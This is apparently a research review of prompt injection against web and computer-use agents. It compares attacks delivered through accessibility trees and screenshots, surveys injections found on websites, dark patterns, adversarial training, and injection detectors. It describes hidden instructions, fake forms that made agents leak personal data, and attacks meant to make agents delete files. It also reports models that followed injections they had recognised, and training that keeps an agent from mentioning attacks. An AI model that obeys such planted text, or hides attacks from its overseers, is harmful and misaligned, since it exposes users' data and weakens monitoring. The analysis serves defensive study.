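Some of the 2,703 may be easier to see than this suggests. The most common sign of hiding, found in 2,397 cases, was a contrast ratio below 4.5, a minimum from accessibility guidelines. Most people can read medium grey text on white, which falls just below that minimum. In 1,802 cases, the text was outside the visible part of the window, but a user may have been able to reach some of it by scrolling. Of the instances counted as visible, 69% were at the top left of the page and almost none were in footers, which would make sense if the check often counted text lower on the page as hidden.

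This may help explain why Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got a very different result. In its 2026 monitoring data, visible plain text was the most common way to deliver an instruction, at 37.8%. Two of its examples were in page footers. The two teams also used different samples. Unit 42 reported what its own systems had detected, and its list of delivery methods doesn't include HTTP headers.

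### Who places the text and why

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instances found in Common Crawl. Contributors to platforms, such as employers who post job advertisements, had placed 17.6%. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, which an outsider could use to attack visitors to someone else's site.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by purpose. Many have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

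| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the model's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Many site owners are defending their content. Some forbid AI companies from training on it. Others ask any AI visitor to include a telltale phrase in its reply, which lets an employer spot automated job applications. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but it can also be defensive. Most disruptive instructions ask for nonsense, and an owner who wants scrapers to fail has as much reason to write one as a vandal does.

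The totals also depend heavily on copied templates. Of 363 templates, 54 account for 95% of the instances, and one appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

Google found a similar mixture in its scan of Common Crawl, including pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, and instructions for AI tools to add context to their summaries. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Attempts to steal data or delete files were few and crude, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

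Some criminals already use the method. Unit 42 found a fraudulent advertisement for "military" glasses on a page with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, but knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a real review system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both raised their sites in search results so that agents would find them, and used page styling to hide the instructions.

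### Whether models follow what is already there

Khodayari and colleagues tested a random sample of 100 of the instructions they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Each model received every page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every response.

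| Representation | What it contains | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | the page's text with all tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | an outline of the rendered page, made with the browser tool Playwright | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML content | tags, attributes, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | the whole response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

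The three smallest models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Based on the published totals, the three smallest models also account for about 26 of the 30 instructions followed in the other three representations, which include structure. The ten larger models followed about 27 instructions in 1,000 plain-text trials and about four in 3,000 trials of the other representations.

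In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to structural cues. HTML shows that a passage is in a comment or has a style that hides it, which gives the model a reason to distrust it. In plain text, the same passage looks like any other paragraph. This explanation is plausible, but their trials don't rule out others.

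More frequent failures among the models given HTML can't be the main cause of the difference. Most errors occurred because the page was too long for the model, and such a run can't count as a success for the attacker. But even if 8% of the failed runs would otherwise have followed the instruction, the highest rate observed for any group, the rate would rise only to 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for the raw response, both still well below 3.9%.

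Some instructions may also never have reached the models. Khodayari and colleagues don't report checking that each one survived in all four representations. Removing the tags normally removes comments, attributes and headers too, so the plain-text rate may be too low and the true gap between plain text and HTML even larger. If the snapshot left out text that the page doesn't display, its 1.1% partly reflects instructions the models never received.

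Length is harder to rule out. An instruction takes up a much smaller part of a long HTML file than of a short text, and a model may overlook it or give it little weight. The font experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that this matters. Their instructions used an unusual font but no style that hid them, yet models followed them less often on web pages than in PDFs. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to interference from the HTML markup. Web pages and PDFs also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the structural explanation.

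The models' warnings support the same conclusion. The closed-source models identified an injection in 25.1% of trials, and their detection rate was relatively high even with plain text, so the wording alone must often have been enough to trigger a warning.

A PDF's structure can help a trained detector find attacks. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) trained a detector on both the extracted text and signs of how that text was placed and drawn in the file. It classified 95.9% of a balanced test set correctly, while an existing detector that received only the text missed most of the attacks. But this result doesn't show that a general model summarising a page will notice such signs, because the detector was trained to use them.

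Two further sets of trials would separate the explanations. In the first, the tester would add harmless filler to the plain text until it was as long as the HTML. If compliance fell, length would explain at least part of the gap. In the second, the tester would keep the HTML but change the styles so that the instruction looked like an ordinary paragraph. If compliance rose, the models must have been using the signs that the instruction was hidden. Until someone runs these trials, the existing ones support only the narrower conclusion that reducing a page to plain text makes models more likely to follow the instructions that websites contain today.

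### What a determined attacker could add

The trials used instructions that people had left on websites, often as a joke or a protest and mostly for crawlers. Nobody had tailored them to a particular model or task, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker's tailored instructions would succeed.

Liu, Xu and colleagues hid their own instructions in documents, then asked six models questions about the documents. They used the system prompt to tell the models not to trust the documents. Even so, when the documents were text, in 62% to 98% of cases five of the six models followed an instruction to add a marker to the answer or to reformat it, compared with 3.9% for plain text in the web trials. The sixth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, followed these instructions in at most 5.1% of cases.

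The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and because adding a marker is a harmless request and a model might refuse a dangerous one more often. But Liu, Xu and colleagues also used fixed instructions, and in their other tests, varying the instructions made attacks more successful. In the attack that replaced the whole answer, rewording the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's compliance by 18 to 30 percentage points. In the two milder attacks, images had given the models considerable protection. Letting the attacker try eight versions of the instruction largely removed that protection for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while GPT-5-nano stayed protected.

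Harmful requests show a similar difference. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added instructions to images of documents to try to make models call a tool the user hadn't asked for. Instructions written in the style of an earlier benchmark never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and worked on GPT-5.5 in 9% of cases. But an attack that adapted to each model's replies succeeded in 47% of cases against both.

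## The same attack sent through the tree, the screenshot or both

Many agents read both the accessibility tree and a screenshot, so an attack can reach them through either. To find out which route is more dangerous, a tester has to keep the attack the same and change only the view that carries it. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the attack or from how well the agent works with each view.

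### One attack, three deliveries

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. Their agent, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, received both a tree and a screenshot at every step. It worked on 125 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web exercises such as choosing a date or copying values from a table into a form. The agent's instructions contained invented personal data, including a password and a credit card number, for use only when a task required it.

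Another copy of Gemma-3-27B acted as the attacker. It received the clean page and the agent's task, but not the user's data. At each step it added deceptive content to the page, such as a fake form, to make the agent reveal the data. The browser then produced a new tree and screenshot, both containing the addition. Liu and colleagues could then give the agent the altered tree with a clean screenshot, the altered screenshot with a clean tree, or both altered views. In all three cases, the attacker worked the same way and produced a complete attack.

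Each task ran eight times in each condition, for 1,000 runs per condition. A run counted as a leak if personal data appeared in one of the agent's actions.

| View carrying the attack | Task done, data safe | Data leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 63.1% |
| Tree | 15.9% | 24.1% | 60.0% |
| Screenshot | 15.6% | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% | 48.5% |

The attack reduced task success by about the same amount whether it was sent through the tree, the screenshot or both. But the agent leaked the data more often when the screenshot was altered, and more often failed without leaking anything when the tree was altered.

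The standard error is 1.4 points for the leak rate with the tree and 1.5 points for each of the other two. For a difference between two independent rates, the standard errors combine as

$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$$

The 10.3-point gap between altering the tree and altering the screenshot is about five standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 14 points. The 1.3-point gap between altering the screenshot alone and altering both could easily be due to chance, with an interval from about −3 to +5 points. The results give good evidence that the altered screenshot was more dangerous than the altered tree, but no evidence that altering the tree as well increased the danger.

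These standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 1,000 runs as independent even though each task was run eight times. If all eight runs of a task always ended the same way, the experiment would amount to only 125 runs. Each standard error would then be $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as large, and the gap between tree and screenshot would be only 1.8 standard errors. Outcomes vary more than that in practice, and using the same tasks in every condition makes the comparison more precise, so the gap is probably real.

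### Why a clean second view did not protect the agent

When the fake form appeared only in the screenshot, the agent could have noticed that it was missing from the tree. It still leaked data almost as often as when the form was in both.

The agent had instructions to describe the screenshot and explain how it related to the tree, but no instructions to look for contradictions or to stop if it found one. Giving a model two views evidently doesn't make it check one against the other, which is one reason to have separate software compare them and raise an alarm if they conflict.

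The two views also didn't act as independent risks. If the tree and the screenshot each had a separate chance of deceiving the agent, altering both would have caused leaks in

$$1 - (1 - 0.241)(1 - 0.344) \approx 50\%$$

of runs, but the actual rate was 35.7%. Perhaps the same tasks were vulnerable through either view, or perhaps the agent mostly followed the screenshot whenever it showed a form.

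It is harder to tell whether a clean screenshot protects an agent from an altered tree. Leaks were 11.6 points less common when only the tree was altered than when both views were. The clean screenshot may have led the agent to conclude that there was no form to fill in, or the altered screenshot, which the agent didn't see, may have been the more persuasive half of the attack. Testing an altered tree with no screenshot would separate these explanations. If leaks became more common without the clean screenshot, the screenshot must have been protecting the agent.

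Liu and colleagues counted any personal data in the agent's actions as a leak, whether or not it would have reached an attacker. The agent refers to elements by their numbers in the tree, but a fake field that appears only in the screenshot has no number. To fill it in, the agent would have to guess a number, use the field's label or type the data into a real box, and any of these would count as a leak. Some of the 34.4% may therefore be attempts that would not have delivered the data to a real attacker, though they still show that the screenshot had deceived the agent.

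Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack worked better through the screenshot because safety training relies mostly on text, which leaves models more vulnerable to deception in pictures. The test's design could also explain the difference. The attacker's instructions encouraged it to use position and visual style, which the tree mostly leaves out. The task area in MiniWoB++ is also only 160 by 210 pixels, so a fake form could cover much of it in the screenshot, while in the tree the form added a few lines and left the real controls listed below. The same form would cover a much smaller share of the screen on a full-sized page.

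An attack can be more dangerous as text than as a picture. In the document tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, models followed some instructions much less often from page images than from text. Those instructions were sentences for the model to read, and putting them in an image gave them no visual advantage.

### Adding the tree to a screenshot

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole desktop. The user asks for help with a task such as installing a program, and the agent looks up the steps in a forum, a chat or a shared file. An attacker has added text there that directs the agent to harm the user's computer, for example by deleting a file. The benchmark combines nine user tasks with 24 attack goals. Each of the 216 combinations has four versions, because the user's request can be general or detailed and the attack can be in code or ordinary language,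 which makes 864 examples.

Each test started on the page that contained the attack, so an agent couldn't appear safe just by failing to find it. The agents tried each example three times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. Most tests used screenshots alone, but Liao and colleagues also tried adding the tree. The middle column below gives the screenshot results for detailed requests only.

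| Agent | Screenshot | Screenshot, detailed requests | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 65.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 37.3% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 34.8% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 28.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.5% | 38.7% |
| Operator, safety checks always approved | 30.9% | 21.1% | 20.7% |
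| Operator | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.5% |

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time, asks the user to confirm risky actions. The second-to-last row gives its results if an inattentive user approves everything. Adding the tree lowered attack success for six of the seven set-ups, and the small rise for Operator with its checks could be due to chance. Liao and colleagues suggest that the tree's text helps agents recognise an injection.

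However, the runs with the tree and those with the screenshot may not have covered the same examples. The percentages with the tree are consistent with about 213 examples, and those with the screenshot with about 834. The tree runs may have covered only one of the four versions of each combination, and results differ between versions. If they used the detailed requests, they should be compared with the middle column. In that case, the tree made almost no difference for three of the agents but lowered attack success by 11 or 12 points for GPT-4o and the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they used the general requests, the tree's benefit was larger than it appears. Attack success against Operator with its checks always approved, for example, would have dropped from 41.4% to 20.7%.

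The agents also completed fewer of the user's tasks with the tree. The rate fell from 96.2% to 84.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 76.8% to 60.6% for Operator. An agent that completes fewer tasks might also fail at attacks it attempts, so Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each agent at least attempted the attack. All seven set-ups attempted it less often with the tree, and the rate for GPT-4o as the agent fell from 92.5% to 79.2%. For five of the seven, the ratio of successful attacks to attempts changed by only a few points, so fewer attacks succeeded mainly because the agents attempted fewer. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the ratio dropped from 42% to 28%.

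Counting any success in three attempts makes these rates higher than single-run rates like those from the Gemma experiment. The average rate for a single run can be worked out from the shares of examples in which the attack succeeded at least once, at least twice and all three times:

$$\text{rate per run} = \frac{P(\ge 1) + P(\ge 2) + P(3)}{3}$$

For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshots, the attack worked at least once in three runs on 42.9% of examples, at least twice on 32.5% and all three times on 21.6%, an average of 32.3% per run. About half of the examples that worked at least once did not work every time, so running each only once would have missed many of this agent's weaknesses.

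### Adding a screenshot to the tree

By contrast, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that adding a screenshot to the tree made no significant difference to how often attacks succeeded on the calendar site. The attacker had changed the text of a calendar event, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button.

This test may have missed an effect for two reasons besides its wide margin of error. The attacks were text that the tree already contained, so the screenshot mostly repeated the same words. The runs were also less varied than you might expect from about 105 per set-up, since three calendar tasks with 35 attack texts each would give that total. A screenshot could matter more for other tasks, or for attacks that use the page's appearance.

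The type of control made a much larger difference than the screenshot. In a separate test on an imitation of Gmail, three models that read only the tree faced 35 attacks in two versions, one with buttons and one with links.

| Model | Button | Link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 6% |

In a tree, a button and a link with the same label differ mainly in the word that gives their role. An attack can therefore be much more effective because of how it is presented, even when the agent never receives a picture.

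### Manipulative designs in each view

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) uses 700 tasks to measure how often dark patterns work on agents. Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they didn't intend. For example, a shop might add an extra product to the cart, or word a privacy question so that the natural answer gives consent. Across the agents in the main tests, the designs worked in 60% to 79% of runs on generated websites, compared with 31% for people. On copies of the same sites without the designs, the agents completed nearly every task.

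Cuvin and colleagues tested GLM-4.5V, an open model that accepts text and images, on the generated sites. To compare views, they gave it either the tree or a screenshot with set-of-marks.

| Outcome | Tree | Screenshot with set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|
| The design worked | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| The agent completed the task | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Failure | 26.7% | 11.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per view, so the design worked on 27 tasks with the tree and 39 with the screenshot. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

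An agent can complete a task and still fall for the design, for instance by buying the right flowers together with a vase the user didn't want. If "failure" means that the agent did neither, the user got exactly what they asked for in 17 of 60 tasks with the tree and 14 of 60 with the screenshot. The user was no better off with the screenshot, even though the agent finished more tasks with it.

Part of the gap seems to come from capability, because a design can influence an agent only if the agent gets far enough to encounter it. If we leave the failures out of the same counts, the design worked in 27 of 44 tasks with the tree (61%) and 39 of 53 with the screenshot (74%). This reduces the gap from 20 points to 12, and the remaining gap could be chance. The correction is rough because the view also affects which tasks fail.

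A low attack success rate can be misleading when the agent also fails at its tasks. In a third condition, GLM-4.5V received only the coordinates of the clickable elements. The designs worked in 6.7% of tasks, but the agent completed none. Both rates were higher for the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models. The designs worked in 58.8% of runs on the 7B version and 73.7% on the 72B version, while the share of tasks completed rose from 11.5% to 38.6%.

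Cuvin and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between views to the visual cues that some designs exploit. This makes sense for a large coloured button beside a faded one, because the tree may list both the same way. It explains pre-ticked options less well, since a tree normally marks them as checked. Results broken down by design type and view would show whether the visual designs account for the gap.

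### Why the results differ

The four studies changed different things:

| Study | Agent | Change | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B, always with both views | Attack in the screenshot instead of the tree | 24.1% to 34.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | Seven set-ups | Tree added to the screenshot | Lower for six |
| *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Screenshot added to the tree | 8.7% to 10.5%, within chance |
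| Cuvin and colleagues | GLM-4.5V | Marked screenshot instead of the tree | 45.0% to 65.0% |

Adding a view is different from replacing one, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Let $A_T$, $A_S$ and $A_{TS}$ stand for attack success when the agent reads the tree, the screenshot or both. All four results are compatible with

$$A_T \le A_{TS} \le A_S$$

In that case an agent would be safest with the tree alone and least safe with the screenshot alone. Adding the tree to a screenshot would make the agent safer, while adding a screenshot to the tree would have no effect or make it slightly less safe. No study measured all three rates with the same agent and attacks, so this ordering is only a hypothesis. It would be simple to test, since the browser can produce both views from one altered page.

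Even if the ordering held for these attacks, it would not hold for all attacks, because they depend on different features of a page. A fake dialog loses its size, colour and position in the tree, while a command in a forum post reads much the same in either view. Hidden text reverses the ordering, because it may reach an agent that reads the tree and never appear in the screenshot. A builder who chose the tree because of the *DECEPTICON* result would reduce one risk but increase the risk from hidden text.

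An agent's capability also differs between views, and an agent that often gets stuck will carry out few attacks, whatever its judgement. A fair comparison should therefore report, for each view, how often the agent completes harmless tasks, how often it attempts the attack, and how often the attack succeeds. Of these four studies, only Liao and colleagues' reports attempts separately.

All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Liao and colleagues later tested newer Claude models with screenshots on 50 of their most dangerous examples, and this time the agent had to find the attacker's page itself. Attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6.

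The two 50% figures have different causes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the page in 15 cases and failed to complete the attack in seven. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the page every time, and in the 25 cases where the attack failed, it had identified the injection and refused to follow it. As models improve, their resistance to attacks depends less on failing at the task and more on recognising and refusing injections. The gap between views could shrink if models do this equally well with text and pictures, but these tests used only one view, so they can't show whether that's the case.

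### Attacks in the picture itself

Some attacks change only an image, so they don't appear in the tree. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) reports that image changes too small for people to notice led shopping agents to ignore the user's price limit. The attacks succeeded in about 80% of cases when the attacker had access to the model's internals, and in 35% to 41% without that access against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the choice before acting and using a more robust image encoder together reduced the success rate to below 10%, with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

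Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, found that changing both the image and the text in a seller's own listing steered agents' choices more effectively than leading earlier methods did.

Visible instructions can be effective too. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested them in 306 cases on imitations of five services, including Amazon and Booking.com. On some services, the instructions deceived computer-use agents in up to 51% of cases and browser agents in up to 100%. Cao and colleagues call this visual prompt injection, but the instructions were also in the HTML, so the results don't isolate the effect of the picture.

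### Training an agent against attacks on both views

After measuring how often Gemma leaked data, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version, Gemma-3-12B, to resist attacks that alter both views at once. They call the method DMAST, and it has three stages:

1. The small model imitates successful runs by Gemma-3-27B, both with and without an attacker. It also imitates successful attacks, because it will later play both roles.
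2. Liu and colleagues take steps from successful runs on clean pages, add an attack to each page, and keep the original action as the correct answer. A helper model that receives both the clean and the altered page writes a short line of reasoning leading to that action, without mentioning the attack. The small model learns from these examples.
3. The small model plays both agent and attacker, with different instructions for each role, and learns from the outcomes.

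The last stage uses these rewards:

| Outcome | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Task done, data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data leaked | −1 | +1 |

The agent loses a point even when it fails safely, so it can't do well by refusing to act. For each task, training compares 16 runs with one another. A run with reward $r$ gets the score

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

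where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent succeeds safely in four runs and fails or leaks data in 12. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each good run scores about +1.7 and each bad one −0.6. Training makes the actions in the good runs more likely. A rare success gets a high score, which helps when an agent rarely withstands an attack.

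Liu and colleagues evaluated the trained model on MiniWoB++ exercises held out of training and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark with larger and more realistic websites. Gemma-3-27B was the attacker in both evaluations.

| Agent | VisualWebArena: leaks | VisualWebArena: tasks done safely | MiniWoB++: leaks | MiniWoB++: tasks done safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
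| Untrained, with security instructions | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| DMAST | 21.4% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 25.7% |
| DMAST, with security instructions | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Training roughly halved the leaks on VisualWebArena, a drop of about three standard errors. The leak rate was still 36.7% after the second stage, so most of the improvement came from the last one. The agent also completed more tasks on VisualWebArena, up from 6.2% to 10.2%, but that is a difference of about four tasks and could be chance. On MiniWoB++, which resembles the training tasks, the agent clearly completed more.

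Security instructions alone reduced leaks more than training did. Liu and colleagues argue that the instructions made the agent too cautious to act, because it completed only 3.1% of the VisualWebArena tasks. The evidence that the instructions make an agent less useful is weak, however, because 3.1% is about three tasks instead of six, and they didn't reduce task success on MiniWoB++. Combining the instructions with training gave the fewest leaks on both benchmarks, although on VisualWebArena the combination was only one point better than the instructions alone.

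The final tests may also have been too easy, because the attacker, Gemma-3-27B, had not been trained to attack. The small model's own attacks succeeded roughly three times as often after five rounds of the last training stage. Liu and colleagues tested only attempts to steal personal data, not attempts to make an agent buy the wrong product or delete a file. The trained model still completed only about one VisualWebArena task in ten.

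Every attack in DMAST's training appeared in both the tree and the screenshot, so the training doesn't teach an agent to compare the two. It also teaches the agent not to mention the attack in its reasoning. That may keep the agent focused on its task, but it removes a signal that a user or a monitoring program could have used. An agent trained this way might ignore a fake password form on the shop's page and finish ordering the lamp without telling the user about the form.

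## Injection detectors given different views of one page

Builders who don't trust an agent to resist attacks can use separate software to screen each page first. This detector may be a small trained classifier or a general language model instructed to judge whether the page contains an injection. Like the agent, it receives a particular view of the page, such as its text or a picture of it, and it may catch an attack in one view that it misses in another.

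### Keeping the injection in every view

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test that keeps the page and the injection the same while changing the view. It has 38,675 pairs, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot.

Most of the injections, 32,187, are real ones that a browser agent in everyday use encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues kept the injected text unchanged but rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy. The other 6,488 injections come from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

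After producing the views, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to check that the injection appeared in all four. If it didn't, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, dropping the pair after three failures. Without this check, a detector could miss an attack in Markdown because the conversion had deleted it, and the miss would look like a weakness of the detector.

The check should also reject text that exists only in the code, so the results show little about hidden text. Yet the labels on 2,030 pairs place the injection in an HTML comment, hidden text, a hidden form field or a data attribute, none of which a browser normally displays. The labels may record where the text was before it was moved, or the check may have let some of these pairs through.

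The choice of injections probably makes detection look easier than it is. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each voted twice on every candidate page, and a page needed four of the six votes to stay. This excluded attacks that these models overlooked, and GPT-5.5 was later one of the models tested.

### Detection from code, Markdown and tree

Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the three text views of 9,175 test pairs. They published F1, accuracy and false-positive rates. Because half of the pages contain an attack, recall follows from the other figures:

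$$\text{recall} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 + \text{false-positive rate}$$

Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate, in percent. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the benchmark's other pairs.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0 / 1.4 | 93.8 / 7.4 | 91.9 / 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5 / 14.3 | 96.7 / 15.1 | 96.1 / 13.8 |
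| GPT-5.5 | 97.6 / 21.0 | 97.1 / 21.2 | 96.8 / 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1 / 22.7 | 97.7 / 19.2 | 97.6 / 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9 / 25.3 | 98.1 / 21.0 | 99.2 / 27.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.2 / 45.9 | 88.0 / 33.3 | 90.1 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 94.8 / 48.4 | 72.2 / 28.8 | 90.0 / 39.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6 / 30.3 | 62.0 / 14.8 | 73.7 / 35.0 |

The models' ranking by F1 depends on the view. GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beats the other two on Markdown and the tree. Across 17 detectors, the HTML and Markdown rankings have a Kendall's τ of 0.79, so about one in ten pairs of detectors changes order.

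Among the strongest models, false alarms cause most of these changes in ranking. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 catch 97% to 99% of the attacks in every text view. Gemini 3.1 Pro moves ahead because it wrongly flags fewer clean pages in Markdown and the tree than in HTML.

Weaker models miss many more attacks in Markdown. Chen and colleagues report that recall there drops by 13.69 to 15.91 points for attempts to override the agent's preferences, lures based on its tools, and attempts to give it a new role, but by only 4.17 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. Explicit commands are recognisable from their words alone, while detecting the subtler types may depend more on where the text sits in the page's code.

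But the weaker models also flag fewer clean pages in Markdown, so part of the drop is because they flag fewer pages of any kind. GPT-5.4 nano's recall is 23 points lower in Markdown than in HTML, and its false-positive rate is 20 points lower. GPT-OSS 20B is slightly more accurate in Markdown (73.6%) than in HTML (71.6%).

Cut-off text could be another cause, because Chen and colleagues limited Markdown inputs to 40,000 characters after they had checked the views. The limit seems to have had little effect, though. GPT-6 Astra missed only 3.3% of the attacks in Markdown, and it would rarely have flagged a page whose injection had been cut off. If we allow for its false alarms on clean pages, the limit removed the injection from at most about 4% of the attacked pages.

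#### A detector trained on pairs

BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector has 0.8 billion parameters and gives each page a score. If an attacked page scores $s_a$ and its clean twin scores $s_c$, training minimises

$$\frac{\ell(-s_a) + \ell(s_c)}{2} + \lambda\,\ell(m - s_a + s_c), \qquad \ell(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

The function $\ell$ is close to zero when $z$ is well below zero and grows steadily as $z$ rises above it. The first term therefore penalises a low score for the attacked page or a high score for the clean one. The last term is large unless the attacked page scores at least $m$ higher than its twin, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The twins share their topic, layout and ordinary instructions, so the detector can't succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of page.

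It had the highest F1 in every text view, but it trained on pages made the same way as the test pages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this can matter by testing 15 released detectors on text that agents receive from their tools. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark whose inputs were in its training data. It caught 2.1% in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools for email, banking and travel. PIGuard had also trained on most of the attack instructions in a third benchmark, but only as short prompts. It caught those attacks inside tool outputs no more often than unfamiliar ones. A detector trained on one view of a page may therefore fail on another, even if it trained on the same attack.

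BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on all three text views and still does best on HTML. The HTML may contain clues about where the text sits, or inserting the injection may have left traces in the code that disappear in the other views. A test on untouched pages from live websites would help separate these explanations.

#### What false alarms cost

An agent may read many pages for one task, so a modest false-positive rate per page can become a high rate per task. If GPT-6 Astra screened the trees of ten clean pages and its errors were independent, it would let all ten through only about 23% of the time. Liu measured a similar effect in AgentDojo, where a detector that flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

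Half of the pages in BrowseSafe++ contain an attack, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found injections in eight of every million pages on the web. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would raise more than a thousand false alarms for every real injection.

### Detection from screenshots

Chen and colleagues tested four general models and a second version of BrowseSafe-Guard on full-page screenshots. The table compares each detector's F1 on screenshots with its F1 on its best text view.

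| Detector | Best text view | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 93.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.23 | 78.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 64.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.43 | 37.53 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | not tested | 34.46 |

F1 exaggerates some of these differences. A detector that flagged every page would get an F1 of 66.7 on this test, higher than the screenshot scores of three of the five detectors. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as accurate with screenshots (65.2%) as with HTML (65.5%), but with screenshots it flagged far fewer pages, both with and without injections. GPT-5.4 nano did perform worse with the screenshot. Its recall fell from 90% with the tree to 25%, while its false-positive rate fell from 39% to 7%.

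The instructions may have made the screenshots harder to judge, because Chen and colleagues used the same detection policy for every view, and it refers throughout to HTML content. They also didn't test the strongest general models on screenshots, so the gap for those models is unknown.

Some attacks are easier to detect from the picture. *WAInjectBench* gave text detectors the injected passages and image detectors screenshots containing them. All the text detectors combined caught 1.4% of the pop-up attacks, while GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. For forms with explicit instructions to enter personal data, the best text detector caught all of them and GPT-4o caught 78%. The comparison is less direct than in BrowseSafe++ because the text detectors received only the passage, while the image detectors received the whole screen.

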